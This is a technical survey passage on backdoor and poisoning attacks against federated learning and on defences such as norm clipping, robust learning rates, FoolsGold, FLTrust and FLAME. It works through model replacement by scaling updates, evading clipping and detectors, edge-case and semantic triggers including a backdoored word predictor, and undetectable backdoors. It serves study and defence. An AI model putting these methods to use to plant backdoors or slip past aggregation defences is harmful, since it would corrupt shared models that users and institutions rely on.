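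The objective is a reason for caution because minimising a weighted sum of losses favours clients whose loss is already low. A malicious client can report a low loss, while an honest client with rare or difficult examples will tend to have a high one. The gradients also affect the weights, and the cap limits any one client's gain, but the clients most at risk of exclusion may again be those with unusual data.

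### Who bears the cost

Malkani measured these effects on real medical data. He used three datasets already divided by institution or region: heart disease records from four hospitals, breast cancer survival data from six regions, and images of skin lesions from six centres. He carried out 54,214 training runs, with each institution and each possible pair taking a turn as the attacker.

Many defences cannot be used with groups this small. To tolerate one attacker, Krum needs five clients and Bulyan needs seven. With four hospitals, the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the other two, so it is identical to the median. Bucketing needs more than two buckets per attacker, but pairing four hospitals gives only two.

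Giving larger hospitals more weight creates another danger. One skin centre holds 53.4% of the training images, so a median weighted by the number of images always equals that centre's update and ignores the other five centres. If that centre turns malicious, it controls the model.

When a large hospital attacks, the model also loses that hospital's honest data. Earlier tests had not separated these two effects, so Malkani retrained each model without the attacking hospital. The table shows the results when the largest skin centre attacks, in percentage points of accuracy averaged over lesion types.

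| Rule | Lost because honest data are missing | Lost because of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Average, weighted by images | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Median | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Median, weighted by images | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Centred clipping | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Centred clipping, weighted by images | 15.6 | 16.1 |

The unweighted median appears to fail, losing 11.3 points in total, but two-thirds of that loss would have occurred if the centre had simply left the project. The attack harms the weighted median more than the weighted average. Malkani advises using the amount of data only after a rule has selected updates by counting clients, or not at all.

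Even without an attacker, robust rules reduce the influence of whichever institution's updates are furthest from the rest. In the heart study this was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, which had 30 training patients and kept between 49% and 66% of an equal share of influence. In the skin study it was the largest centre. The geometric median cut that centre's influence to 43% of an equal share, while the smallest centre's influence rose by more than half and accuracy on the smallest centre's patients increased from 76.6% to 91.3%. Overall accuracy nevertheless fell from 49.6% to 44.2%, because the rule reduced the influence of the centre with the most data. With Krum, overall accuracy fell to 23.2%. Unweighted centred clipping again had little effect on accuracy, which was 49.4%.

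These models were simple, and some hospitals had too few test patients for firm conclusions about them individually. But the heart study also shows that average accuracy can be a misleading measure of safety. Malkani tried a version of *A Little Is Enough* in which the attacker shifts every parameter by one standard deviation. On average, it was the study's mildest attack. The worst-served honest hospital lost only 0.3 points with plain averaging, but 9.5 with the median.

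## Why does a convergence guarantee not rule out a backdoor?

The convergence guarantees for robust aggregation limit the loss on honest clients' data, or the gradient of that loss. A backdoor changes the model's answers on inputs that those data rarely or never contain. A model can therefore satisfy the guarantee and still have a backdoor.

### Artificial and semantic triggers

The bright square that Baruch and colleagues used is an artificial trigger, because the attacker has to add it to each image. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) concentrated on semantic triggers. These are features of the scene or text itself, such as the colour of a car or the first words of a sentence, so the attacker doesn't need to change the input.

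Suppose an attacker wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. A semantic backdoor makes every car that uses the model misread the advertisement on unaltered billboards, whereas without a backdoor he would have to visibly alter hundreds of them. The attacker can also control when the backdoor activates by choosing a feature that nobody else is likely to produce, such as an unusual hat.

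### How one client replaces the model

The attacker starts from the current global model, W, and trains a backdoored version, X, on a mixture of ordinary examples and triggered examples with the wrong label. If the attacker submitted X unchanged, averaging would dilute the backdoor, and honest updates would soon erase the rest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore scale up the update, a method they call model replacement.

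In their version of federated averaging, the server selects m of the n clients and computes

new model = W + (η/n) · [(W₁ − W) + … + (Wₘ − W)],

where Wᵢ is the model from client i and η is the server's own learning rate. The attacker submits

W + (n/η) · (X − W).

The server subtracts W and multiplies the result by η/n, which leaves X − W. Adding this to W gives X. The sum also includes the honest clients' changes, but these largely cancel out once training has nearly converged.

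This attack is a practical form of the lemma that one Byzantine worker can dictate the output of any linear rule. The lemma's attacker had to know the honest updates to subtract them, but this one only has to wait until they are small. If it doesn't know n/η, it can increase the scaling factor from round to round and check whether the backdoor has appeared.

The factor was 100 in both of the paper's main experiments, so the update was conspicuous. If the server checks only the update's length, the attacker can scale it to just below the limit. To evade other detectors, the attacker can add a penalty to its training loss based on whatever the detector measures, such as the distance from W. Baruch and colleagues later used a similar objective for their backdoor. An attacker with several clients can also divide the update among them. When the attacker controlled five of the 100 clients in a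 round, each part looked normal and the attack success rate was still 50%.

### How few attackers it takes

In their image experiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or stood in front of a striped wall. One malicious client in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without affecting clean accuracy. The rate then declined gradually as honest training continued. The test used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs per trigger, so it is weak evidence about green cars in general.

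The second experiment trained a word predictor on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 taking part in each round. The attacker chose the word the model should predict after a particular phrase, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". One update could plant ten such backdoors, each with a success rate of at least 90%, while accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than 1%.

An attacker with more clients gets more chances to take part. The table compares model replacement with ordinary data poisoning over 100 rounds.

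| Task | Share of clients needed for model replacement | Share needed for data poisoning to do about as well |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 1% | 20% |
| Word prediction, 50% success rate | 0.01% (eight clients) | 2.5% (about 2,100 clients) |

The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 400 clients for data poisoning in the word task. Even by that figure, model replacement would need only one-fiftieth as many clients.

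These results are for averaging, which has no Byzantine guarantee. Krum has one, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found it easier to attack than averaging. Near convergence, honest updates scatter in all directions around the current model, so a backdoored model placed close to the current model is nearer to its neighbours than the honest updates are to theirs. Krum therefore selects the backdoored model and uses it alone as the new global model, so the attacker doesn't need to scale anything. In a simulated round with 1,000 clients, Krum was very likely to select the attacker's model even when the attacker controlled only a tiny fraction of the clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues acknowledged that the coordinate-wise median protects against model replacement, but it reduced the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present.

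Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, reached a similar conclusion with a weaker attacker. The attacker controlled one client in ten, could not see the other clients' current updates, and tried to make the model label one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The clients' data were IID, which should make a false update easier to spot.

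The attacker scales up only the part of its update that causes the intended mistake. It alternates between training for that mistake and training to stay accurate on normal pictures and close to the previous round's honest average, so that its update looks ordinary. Krum selected the attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the model learned the mistake while performing well otherwise. Against the median, the attacker needed no scaling, and in 11 of 14 rounds the model gave the wrong label with a confidence of about 0.9.

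The Bagdasaryan and Bhagoji groups both argued that Byzantine-tolerant rules fail against backdoors because the rules were designed against attackers who want to stop the model from learning. A backdoor attacker wants the model to learn well, since nobody will use a bad model. The groups disagreed about each other's attacks. Bhagoji and colleagues objected that model replacement, the Bagdasaryan group's method, fails before the model has converged, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues did find that backdoors planted early fade quickly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected that the Bhagoji group's attack requires the malicious client to take part in every round and affects only one image.

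### What the guarantee leaves open

Let p be the probability that an input drawn from the honest data contains the trigger. If a backdoored model gives the same answers as a clean model on every input without the trigger, its accuracy on the honest data is at most p lower, even if it is wrong on every triggered input.

CIFAR-10 contains 30 green cars among its 50,000 training images, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points. For an artificial trigger such as a specific pixel pattern, p is practically zero, so the backdoor has almost no effect on accuracy.

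Convergence theorems concern the average honest loss and its gradient, and a backdoor that is rarely triggered may barely change either. If a share p of honest inputs contain the trigger and a wrong answer adds at most M to the loss, the backdoor raises the average loss by at most p · M. Triggered inputs also have only weight p in the average gradient, so the gradient can be close to zero at a backdoored model.

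A convergence guarantee limits backdoors whose triggers are common in honest data. If it keeps the model's total error on those data below ε, and a fraction p of the inputs contain the trigger, the attack success rate on those triggered inputs cannot exceed ε/p. With an error of 1% and a trigger that occurs in one input in ten, the limit is 10%. If the trigger occurs in one input in 10,000, the formula gives 10,000%, which places no limit on the attack because a success rate cannot exceed 100% anyway.

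Better aggregation rules don't close this gap. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, established the smallest excess loss that any algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee for a broad class of problems. It is of the order

(f/n) · G²/μ,

where G² is again the limit on honest clients' disagreement and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The trimmed mean with worker momentum achieves it. The limit is the same even if attackers can only corrupt data, so by this measure, protecting against arbitrary updates costs nothing extra.

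The guarantee applies to the honest workers' average loss. If their data are identical, G is zero and the bound on excess loss shrinks to zero as training continues. A backdoor with p = 0 adds nothing to the average loss, so even a perfect guarantee of this kind does not rule it out.

*HPE* (2026), which proposes a backdoor attack on models that learn from unlabelled data, presents convergence as an advantage of the attack. It includes a theorem that the model still converges on its main task under the attack, although the proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

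### Small biases add up

A robust rule still lets attackers shift its output a little in each round, and momentum does not remove a shift that they repeat. The effect over many rounds depends on whether gradients from the honest data counteract the shift.

Let x be how far the model has moved in the backdoor's direction, b the bias that gets through in each round, and γ the learning rate. If the honest loss has curvature μ in that direction, each round changes x to

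x + γ · (b − μx).

The movement stops when x reaches b/μ. With b = 0.01 and μ = 1, the model never moves more than 0.01. If the honest data contain nothing relevant to the backdoor, μ is zero and nothing pulls the model back. At a learning rate of 0.1, x then grows by 0.001 per round and reaches 10 after 10,000 rounds. Weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every parameter towards zero, adds some curvature, but at a common strength of 0.0001, x would still grow to 100.

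*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the first half of this argument in general form. Any defence that removes or limits outlying updates must accept some updates for the model to learn, so it will also accept a backdoored update that is close enough to the honest ones. Such an update may plant only a faint backdoor, however. In a real network, honest training also tends to wear a backdoor away, because the same parameters serve many purposes, so the attacker usually has to submit backdoored updates again.

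### When a guarantee does constrain a backdoor

A guarantee can exclude a backdoor if the honest loss has a single minimum and training ends close to it. For a strongly convex loss, with a curvature of at least μ in every direction, a model whose loss is within ε of the minimum lies no farther from the best model than

r = √(2ε/μ).

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If its weights are within r of the best ones, its score for an input of length ‖x‖ differs from the best model's by at most r · ‖x‖. With ε = 0.005 and μ = 1, r is 0.1, so the score for an input of length 5 can change by at most 0.5. If the best model's score for that input is 1 away from the decision threshold, no attacker can flip the answer, whether or not the input contains a trigger. If μ is only 0.01, r is 1 and the score can change by as much as 5,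 so the bound no longer rules out a flip.

Farhadkhani and colleagues' theorem assumes a weaker condition than strong convexity. The loss must be steep wherever it is above its minimum, but many models may share that minimum. For example, suppose the classifier has two weights, the loss is the squared error, and the second feature is always zero in the honest data. The second weight then has no effect on the honest loss, so the attacker can set it to any value and use a non-zero second feature as the trigger.

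*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) develops this idea for ordinary training on one machine. It defines memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a learner could assign arbitrary labels while still classifying honest data correctly. If the capacity is zero, no attack meets the paper's criteria for success. If a linear model has more dimensions than its data use, an attacker can add a trigger in one of the unused directions. With enough unused dimensions, a random direction works, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the data. The number of poisoned examples required does not grow with the clean dataset, so they may be a very small share of the total.

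Large neural networks have a lot of spare capacity, which leaves room for a backdoor, and their loss has many minima. A smaller network would leave less room but would also be worse at its main task. The error radius may also be large, because no aggregation rule can guarantee a gradient near zero when clients' data differ.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) measured this trade-off in *Attack of the Tails* by planting the same backdoor in networks of different sizes. The backdoor was harder to insert in the smaller networks, but those networks were also less accurate on ordinary inputs.

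### Rare but natural inputs

Wang and colleagues' main contribution was the edge-case backdoor, which acts on inputs that are natural but very rare in the training and test data. They require each such input to have a small but nonzero probability, because a server can more easily recognise inputs that could never occur.

For CIFAR-10, they collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the dataset lacks, and labelled them as trucks. For handwritten characters, they took 7s from old Swedish church records and labelled them as 1s. Other backdoors concerned people in traditional Cretan dress, tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, and sentences about Athens. A model that fails on such inputs may harm a small group of people without visibly changing its average accuracy.

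In the simplest version of the attack, a client mixes these examples with ordinary ones and trains honestly. A more capable attacker can send any update, and during training it repeatedly pulls its model's parameters back within a set distance of the global model. This evades norm clipping, which *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) had examined as a defence against model replacement. The attacker can still scale up its update if it first makes the update small enough.

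The table shows which attacks planted the backdoor when a malicious client took part in one round in ten. RFA is a form of the geometric median.

| Defence | Data poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Data poisoning, tweets | Model poisoning with a distance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| RFA | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Multi-Krum | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
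| Krum | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |

Data poisoning failed against Krum because training on the unusual examples moved the attacker's model too far from the other clients' models. Once the attacker limited that distance, Krum made the attack stronger, because it could discard the honest updates and keep the backdoored one. The attacker had to tune the distance limit to each defence, and Wang and colleagues did not claim that the attack would defeat every defence.

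Their other tests support the idea that biases accumulate. When the attacker took part less often, the backdoor grew more slowly, but it still appeared if training lasted long enough. Norm clipping and RFA also slowed the data-poisoning attack without preventing it.

### Can a defender find the backdoor in the finished model?

Wang and colleagues also proved three results about how hard backdoors are to avoid or detect. The first links backdoors to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model gives the wrong answer. If such alterations exist for the edge-case inputs, changing the weights of a single layer can make the model misclassify those inputs even without the alterations.

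The new layer has to meet two conditions. For every ordinary example, it must produce the same output as before. For every edge-case example, it must produce the output that the altered version would have given. These conditions form a system of linear equations, and the smallest solution changes the layer by at most

ε · √k / ρ,

where ε is the size of the alterations, k is the number of edge-case examples, and ρ measures how distinct all the examples are at that layer.

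Wang and colleagues conclude that ruling out backdoors is at least as hard as eliminating adversarial examples, which remained an open problem. But their theorem assumes a fully connected network with a layer at least as wide as the total number of examples, which for CIFAR-10 is more than 50,000 units. The theorem also covers only the listed examples, not new photographs of the same planes. It does not show that a client could move a federated model to the required weights.

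The second result is that deciding whether a network ever differs from a given correct function is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. This does not imply that typical backdoors are hard to find. The result also assumes that the defender already has the correct function, which would make training unnecessary.

The third result is that a gradient-based search will almost certainly miss a backdoor confined to a tiny region of possible inputs, because the gradient outside that region does not depend on the backdoor. The published proof contains a mistake. It assumes that every feature is uniform between 0 and 1 and defines the region as the inputs whose average feature is at least one half, but this includes half of all inputs. Raising the threshold to three quarters fixes the proof, because the region then has probability at most e^(−n/8) for n features. With 1,000 features,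 a random starting point would practically never fall inside it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to add a backdoor to any model using a digital signature scheme. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. For certain kinds of model, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test can detect the backdoor even with full access to the weights and the random numbers used in training. However, the attacker there trains the whole model, whereas a malicious client in federated learning controls only its own updates.

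### Honest examples are the natural remedy

The most direct way to remove a backdoor is to train on triggered inputs with the correct labels. Wang and colleagues gave honest clients some of the edge-case examples with correct labels, and the attack weakened in all five tasks. It remained fairly strong when the honest clients held half of the examples.

More common triggers can work too. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to photographs of faces, and trained a hair-colour classifier to give the wrong answer when they were present. Another of their triggers was a small blue symbol above a stop sign. They reported high attack success rates and little loss of clean accuracy under the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and two defences designed against backdoors, typically with 10–20% of clients malicious. Some honest clients probably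 have correctly labelled photographs of people in sunglasses, so a near-zero p may not be essential, though it makes a backdoor easier to plant.

Robust aggregation can also reject the honest updates that could counter a backdoor. When Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, Krum never selected an update from any of them. Multi-Krum selected their updates only occasionally, when several of these clients took part in the same round.

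## How do defences built against backdoors work?

Some defences against backdoors limit how much any one client can change the model, some try to detect malicious clients and discard their updates, and others remove the backdoor after training. Robust aggregation assumes an honest majority whose updates are broadly alike. Backdoor defences add to or replace that assumption, for example by assuming that attackers' updates resemble one another, or that the server has some clean data of its own.

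### Clipping and noise

Norm clipping counters model replacement by setting a maximum length, M, for updates. The server replaces each update Δ with

Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M),

which leaves short updates alone and shrinks longer ones to length M. If M is 3, for instance, the server divides an update of length 60 by 20.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, by Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, tested a limit, M, on the size of each client's update. It used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, each treated as one client, and the server sampled 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read the 7s of 30 particular writers as 1s. The attacker knew M, so it trained a backdoored model within M/30 of the current one and multiplied the update by 30, which kept the update just inside the limit.

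In most rounds of Sun and colleagues' experiments, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. With one attacker in every round, limiting update length to 5 did not stop the backdoor, but limiting it to 3 did, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. They also tried the limit of 5 with a little random noise added to every parameter, which blurs the fine adjustments a backdoor relies on. This weakened the attack too and barely reduced clean accuracy. They did not give a method for choosing the limit or the amount of noise.

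The attack's success depended largely on the attackers' share of the clients. One attacker per round corresponds to 3.3% of the clients, or about 112 people, and one every ten rounds corresponds to 0.33%. Even without a defence, the attack became less effective once the share fell below 1%, because of the balance between attackers' and honest clients' updates described in the previous section. With a limit of 3, attackers who make up 3.3% of the clients can move the model by at most 0.1 per round on average, and those who make up 0.33% can move it by at most 0.01. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s by the same writers, so their updates moved the model back.

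Clipping and noise did less well in other tests. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor survived both if the attacker controlled at least 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round. Stricter settings stopped it but greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) tested three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments. Clipping left their success rates between 60% and 70%, and adding noise lowered two of them only to 57% and 55%. Wang and colleagues' edge-case backdoors also survived clipping. Clipping and noise seem to work best when attackers are rare and honest clients hold data that contradict the backdoor.

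### Reversing steps that too few clients support

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, ran a test in which clipping had no effect. A small plus sign in the corner of a picture made the model label sandals as sneakers. The malicious clients, 10% of the total, only poisoned their data and did not scale up their updates. The server clipped every update to a maximum length of 4, when honest updates were about 6 long, and added noise, but the attack success rate was still 100%.

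Their own defence makes the clients vote on each parameter. The server counts how many updates would raise the parameter and how many would lower it. If the two counts differ by at least a threshold θ, it takes the usual step. Otherwise, it takes the same step in the opposite direction:

- change in parameter i = +η · (average update for i), if |sum of the signs| ≥ θ;
- change in parameter i = −η · (average update for i), otherwise.

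Suppose there are ten clients, one of them malicious, with θ = 4 and η = 1. One parameter matters only when the trigger is present. Training on honest data barely moves it, so four honest clients send 0.01 and five send −0.01, while the attacker sends 1. The average is 0.099, but five updates raise the parameter and five lower it. The difference is zero, which is below θ, so the server changes the parameter by −0.099, away from the backdoor. For a parameter that matters for ordinary pictures, most honest clients agree on the direction, so the difference reaches θ and the server applies the average as usual.

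The threshold must be higher than the number of attackers, f, or the attackers could win a vote alone. Ozdayi and colleagues give n − f as the upper end of the range, but this is too high if attackers vote against the honest clients, because the difference between the two sides' votes is then only n − 2f even when all the honest clients agree.

The table shows their results with IID data and 10% malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor turned dogs into horses.

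| Rule | Attack success rate, Fashion-MNIST | Clean accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Attack success rate, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no attack | 1% | 93.5% | 6.6% | 79.0% |
| Average | 100% | 93.4% | 88.6% | 79.4% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 100% | 92.8% | – | – |
| Average with robust learning rate | 0% | 92.9% | 9.0% | 77.5% |

The defence reduces the backdoor's success rate to roughly that of an unattacked model and lowers clean accuracy by at most 1.5 points. It also slows training because the server reverses some useful steps.

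Heterogeneous data make that problem worse, since the vote treats honest disagreement as an attack. In the earlier example of seven hospitals, the two that treated a rare disease sent 1 and the other five sent 0. To tolerate two attackers, θ has to be 3. The rare disease gets only two votes, so the server moves the parameter by −0.29. A median would have left the parameter unchanged, but this rule moves it away from what the rare-disease patients need.

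The accompanying convergence theorem rules out very little. It assumes that each parameter fails the vote less than a quarter of the time, and its bound on the squared gradient includes a term L²M² that does not shrink with more rounds. Here L measures how quickly the gradient can change and M limits the length of the parameter vector. If the loss has a minimum within that limit, the squared gradient of any model within it is already at most 4L²M².

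### When attackers resemble one another

An attacker who can open many false accounts, known as sybils, may outnumber the honest clients. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces FoolsGold, a defence against sybils that needs neither an honest majority nor an estimate of f. It assumes that honest clients have different data and therefore send different updates, while sybils share a goal and send similar ones.

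1. The server adds up everything each client has sent so far. These totals contain less mini-batch noise than a single update.
2. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of totals, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. It reduces some of these similarities to protect honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil. If client j has a closer match somewhere than client i has, the server scales down i's similarity to j.
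4. Each client's weight is 1 minus its highest remaining similarity. The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, then uses a steep function to push them towards 0 or 1.
5. It multiplies each update by its client's weight and adds the results to the model.

Krum is based on the opposite assumption about attackers. It favours updates that lie close to others, which FoolsGold suppresses. For example, seven clients, two of them malicious, might all send updates of length 1. In the first case, the five honest clients have very different data, so their updates are at right angles to one another, and the two sybils send identical updates at right angles to all the honest ones. In the second case, the honest clients have similar data, and any two of their updates have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The two attackers work separately, and their updates are at right angles to each other and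 to all the honest ones.

| | Honest clients differ, attackers alike | Honest clients alike, attackers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Krum score of an honest update | 6 | 0.6 |
| Krum score of a malicious update | 4 | 6 |
| Update that Krum selects | Malicious | Honest |
| FoolsGold weight of an honest client | 1 | 0 |
| FoolsGold weight of a malicious client | 0 | 1 |

Krum adopts the backdoor in the first case and rejects it in the second. FoolsGold gets the first case right, but in the second it discards all five honest clients and gives the attackers full weight.

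The main experiments resembled the first case. Each of ten honest clients held all the images of one MNIST digit, and the sybils held 1s labelled as 7s. FoolsGold prevented the attack even with 990 sybils. Multi-Krum did poorly on these data because the honest updates varied more than the sybils', so it removed the honest ones. FoolsGold was weakest against a single malicious client, because no other client sent similar updates. Fung and colleagues therefore combined it with Multi-Krum, set to remove one update per round, and the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five sybils at the same time.

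Researchers have reported conflicting results for FoolsGold on IID data. Fung and colleagues kept the attack success rate below 1% even when all clients drew from the same data, because mini-batch noise still made honest updates differ. But when Ozdayi and colleagues tested FoolsGold on Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor succeeded every time. They found that FoolsGold gives honest clients with similar data nearly the same weight as the attackers. Fung and colleagues mostly had clients send an update after each mini-batch. Clients that train for longer before sending an update average out more of the noise, which may explain the difference.

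Comparing every pair also scales poorly with the number of clients. It took less than 1.5 seconds with 50 clients, but *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that the work grows with the square of the number of clients and that the server needs a lot of memory to store their models.

### A clean dataset on the server

FoolsGold and Krum both have to guess what honest updates look like. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a reference of its own. The server collects a small clean dataset, typically 100 examples, and computes an update g₀ on it in every round, just as a client would. It then gives each client's update gᵢ a trust score:

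TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)).

An update that points the same way as the server's scores 1, and one that points sideways or backwards scores 0. The server rescales every update to the length of its own and takes the weighted average:

g = (1 / Σⱼ TSⱼ) · Σᵢ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ.

Suppose the server's update is (1, 0). Two honest clients send (0.8, 0.6) and (1.2, −0.9), and two attackers send (−50, 0) and (60, 80). The honest updates both have a trust score of 0.8. The first attacker's update scores 0 and is ignored. The second attacker's scores 0.6 because it points partly in the server's direction, and rescaling reduces its length from 100 to 1. The weighted average is about (0.75, 0.22), compared with (0.8, 0) from the two honest clients alone. The second attacker can no longer dominate the average, but it still changes the second parameter, about which the server's update contains no information.

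A backdoor could use a trigger that is missing from the server's clean examples. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, a set of 100 clean examples has only about a 1% chance of including it. When the trigger is missing, nothing in the server's update directly opposes the backdoor, and FLTrust can only check whether a client's update also helps the main task.

Cao and colleagues evaluated FLTrust on six datasets with 20% malicious clients. They used 100 clients in most tests, 30 for a dataset of phone users' movements and 40 for images of cancer tissue. The malicious clients trained on triggered examples and then scaled up their updates, as in model replacement. The table gives the results for the five datasets on which clients' data differed. Its accuracies are calculated from the published error rates.

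| Dataset | Clean accuracy: average, no attack | Clean accuracy: average, attacked | Clean accuracy: FLTrust, attacked | Attack success rate: average | Attack success rate: FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96% | 98% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 10% | 89% | 100% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 10% | 82% | 100% | 2% |
| Phone users' movements | 97% | 96% | 95% | 81% | 1% |
| Cancer tissue | 90% | 74% | 86% | 20% | 3% |

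Under the same attack on CIFAR-10, the median and trimmed mean both allowed a success rate of 96%. But the attack was crude, because each of the 20 malicious clients multiplied its update by 100. A single attacker needs about that much scaling to replace the whole model, so together they overshot about twentyfold. This probably explains why accuracy under averaging fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, on two datasets. FLTrust automatically cancels this kind of scaling, but a real attacker would want the model to keep working and would send smaller updates.

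Like Zeno, FLTrust needs representative clean data instead of an honest majority. On MNIST, the attack success rate stayed near zero even when 95% of clients were malicious. The clients' updates still improve accuracy considerably, since a model trained only on the server's 100 examples reached 79% on MNIST, compared with 95% for FLTrust.

Cao and colleagues suggest that a company can collect the clean data itself, as Google did by having employees type on Gboard. They also tested biased datasets by drawing a larger share of examples from one class. Without an attack, CIFAR-10 accuracy was unaffected when that share was 40%, but fell to 79% when it was 60% and to 10% when it was 80%. If clients have rare data that the server cannot collect, their honest updates may also point away from the server's and get little weight.

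FLTrust's formal guarantee covers any number of malicious clients, but it depends on a weak lemma. Even if the server's own gradient is exactly right, the lemma allows the combined update to differ from the true gradient by up to twice the gradient's length. A step of the right length in the opposite direction meets that condition, so the lemma cannot show that training makes progress, and the case for FLTrust depends on its experiments.

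### Clustering, clipping and noise together

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, started from the observation that noise can erase a backdoor, but that enough noise to do so alone ruins the model. FLAME first removes or shortens the most dangerous updates so that a little noise can deal with the rest. In each round, the server takes five steps:

1. It measures the angle between every pair of updates, using cosine distance.
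2. It runs a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups. The server requires a cluster to contain more than half of the clients and rejects every update outside it.
3. It computes the length of all the updates, including rejected ones, and takes the median length S as the clipping limit.
4. It shortens any accepted update that is longer than S, then averages them.
5. It adds random noise to every parameter, with a standard deviation of λ · S.

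In an example with seven clients, two are malicious. The honest updates have lengths of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and point in similar directions. The server rejects one malicious update, of length 50, because it points in a different direction. The other, of length 30, passes the filter because it points almost the same way as the honest ones. The server then shortens it to 1.1, the median length of all seven updates. The remaining backdoor is small enough that the noise may hide it.

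The clustering method matters because an attacker can use decoys. Some earlier defences split the updates into two groups and rejected the smaller one. An attacker can defeat them by having a few clients send random updates, which form the smaller group while the backdoored updates join the honest majority. FLAME uses HDBSCAN, which does not fix the number of groups, so it can reject the decoys and the backdoored updates separately.

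Honest updates also become shorter as training progresses. The median length falls with them, whereas a fixed limit would become looser relative to them. With an honest majority, the median cannot exceed the length of the longest honest update.

The clearest evidence for combining the steps comes from a test on network traffic from household devices. The model had to recognise attacks by the Mirai malware, and 40 of the 100 clients tried to make it classify Mirai traffic as normal.

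| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise only: attack success / clean accuracy | After clustering: attack success / clean accuracy | After clustering and clipping: attack success / clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Stopping the backdoor with noise alone required so much of it that clean accuracy fell to 54.2%. After clustering and clipping, a tenth as much noise was enough, and the model lost no accuracy.

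The main evaluation also covered a word predictor trained on Reddit posts from about 80,000 users, and an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. "Constrain-and-scale" is Bagdasaryan and colleagues' version of model replacement that penalises the malicious model during training for looking unusual. The distributed attack splits the trigger into pieces, and each malicious client trains on only one piece.

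| Attack | Dataset | Attack success rate: no defence | Attack success rate: FLAME | Clean accuracy: no defence | Clean accuracy: FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | Reddit | 100% | 0% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| Constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| Constrain-and-scale | Device traffic | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Distributed trigger | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 3.2% | 57.4% | 76.2% |
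| Edge-case | CIFAR-10 | 42.8% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 79.3% |

FLAME nearly eliminated every backdoor, although it lowered clean accuracy by five points against the edge-case attack. In the same evaluation, the constrain-and-scale attack succeeded 100% of the time against Krum on all three datasets. FoolsGold stopped this attack on Reddit, where users write very differently from one another, but failed completely on CIFAR-10, where clients had random samples of the images. The plain median reduced the attack success rate to zero on every dataset, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 50.1%.

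The clustering step is less accurate than these results suggest. On CIFAR-10, only 23.8% of the updates it rejected were malicious, hardly better than rejecting clients at random when 20% are malicious. On Reddit, it removed every malicious update, but 78% of the updates it rejected came from honest users. Clipping and noise must therefore provide much of the protection when clients' data differ, and honest clients with unusual data may often lose their influence on the model. FLAME also fails when more than half of the clients are malicious, because they can then form the largest cluster.

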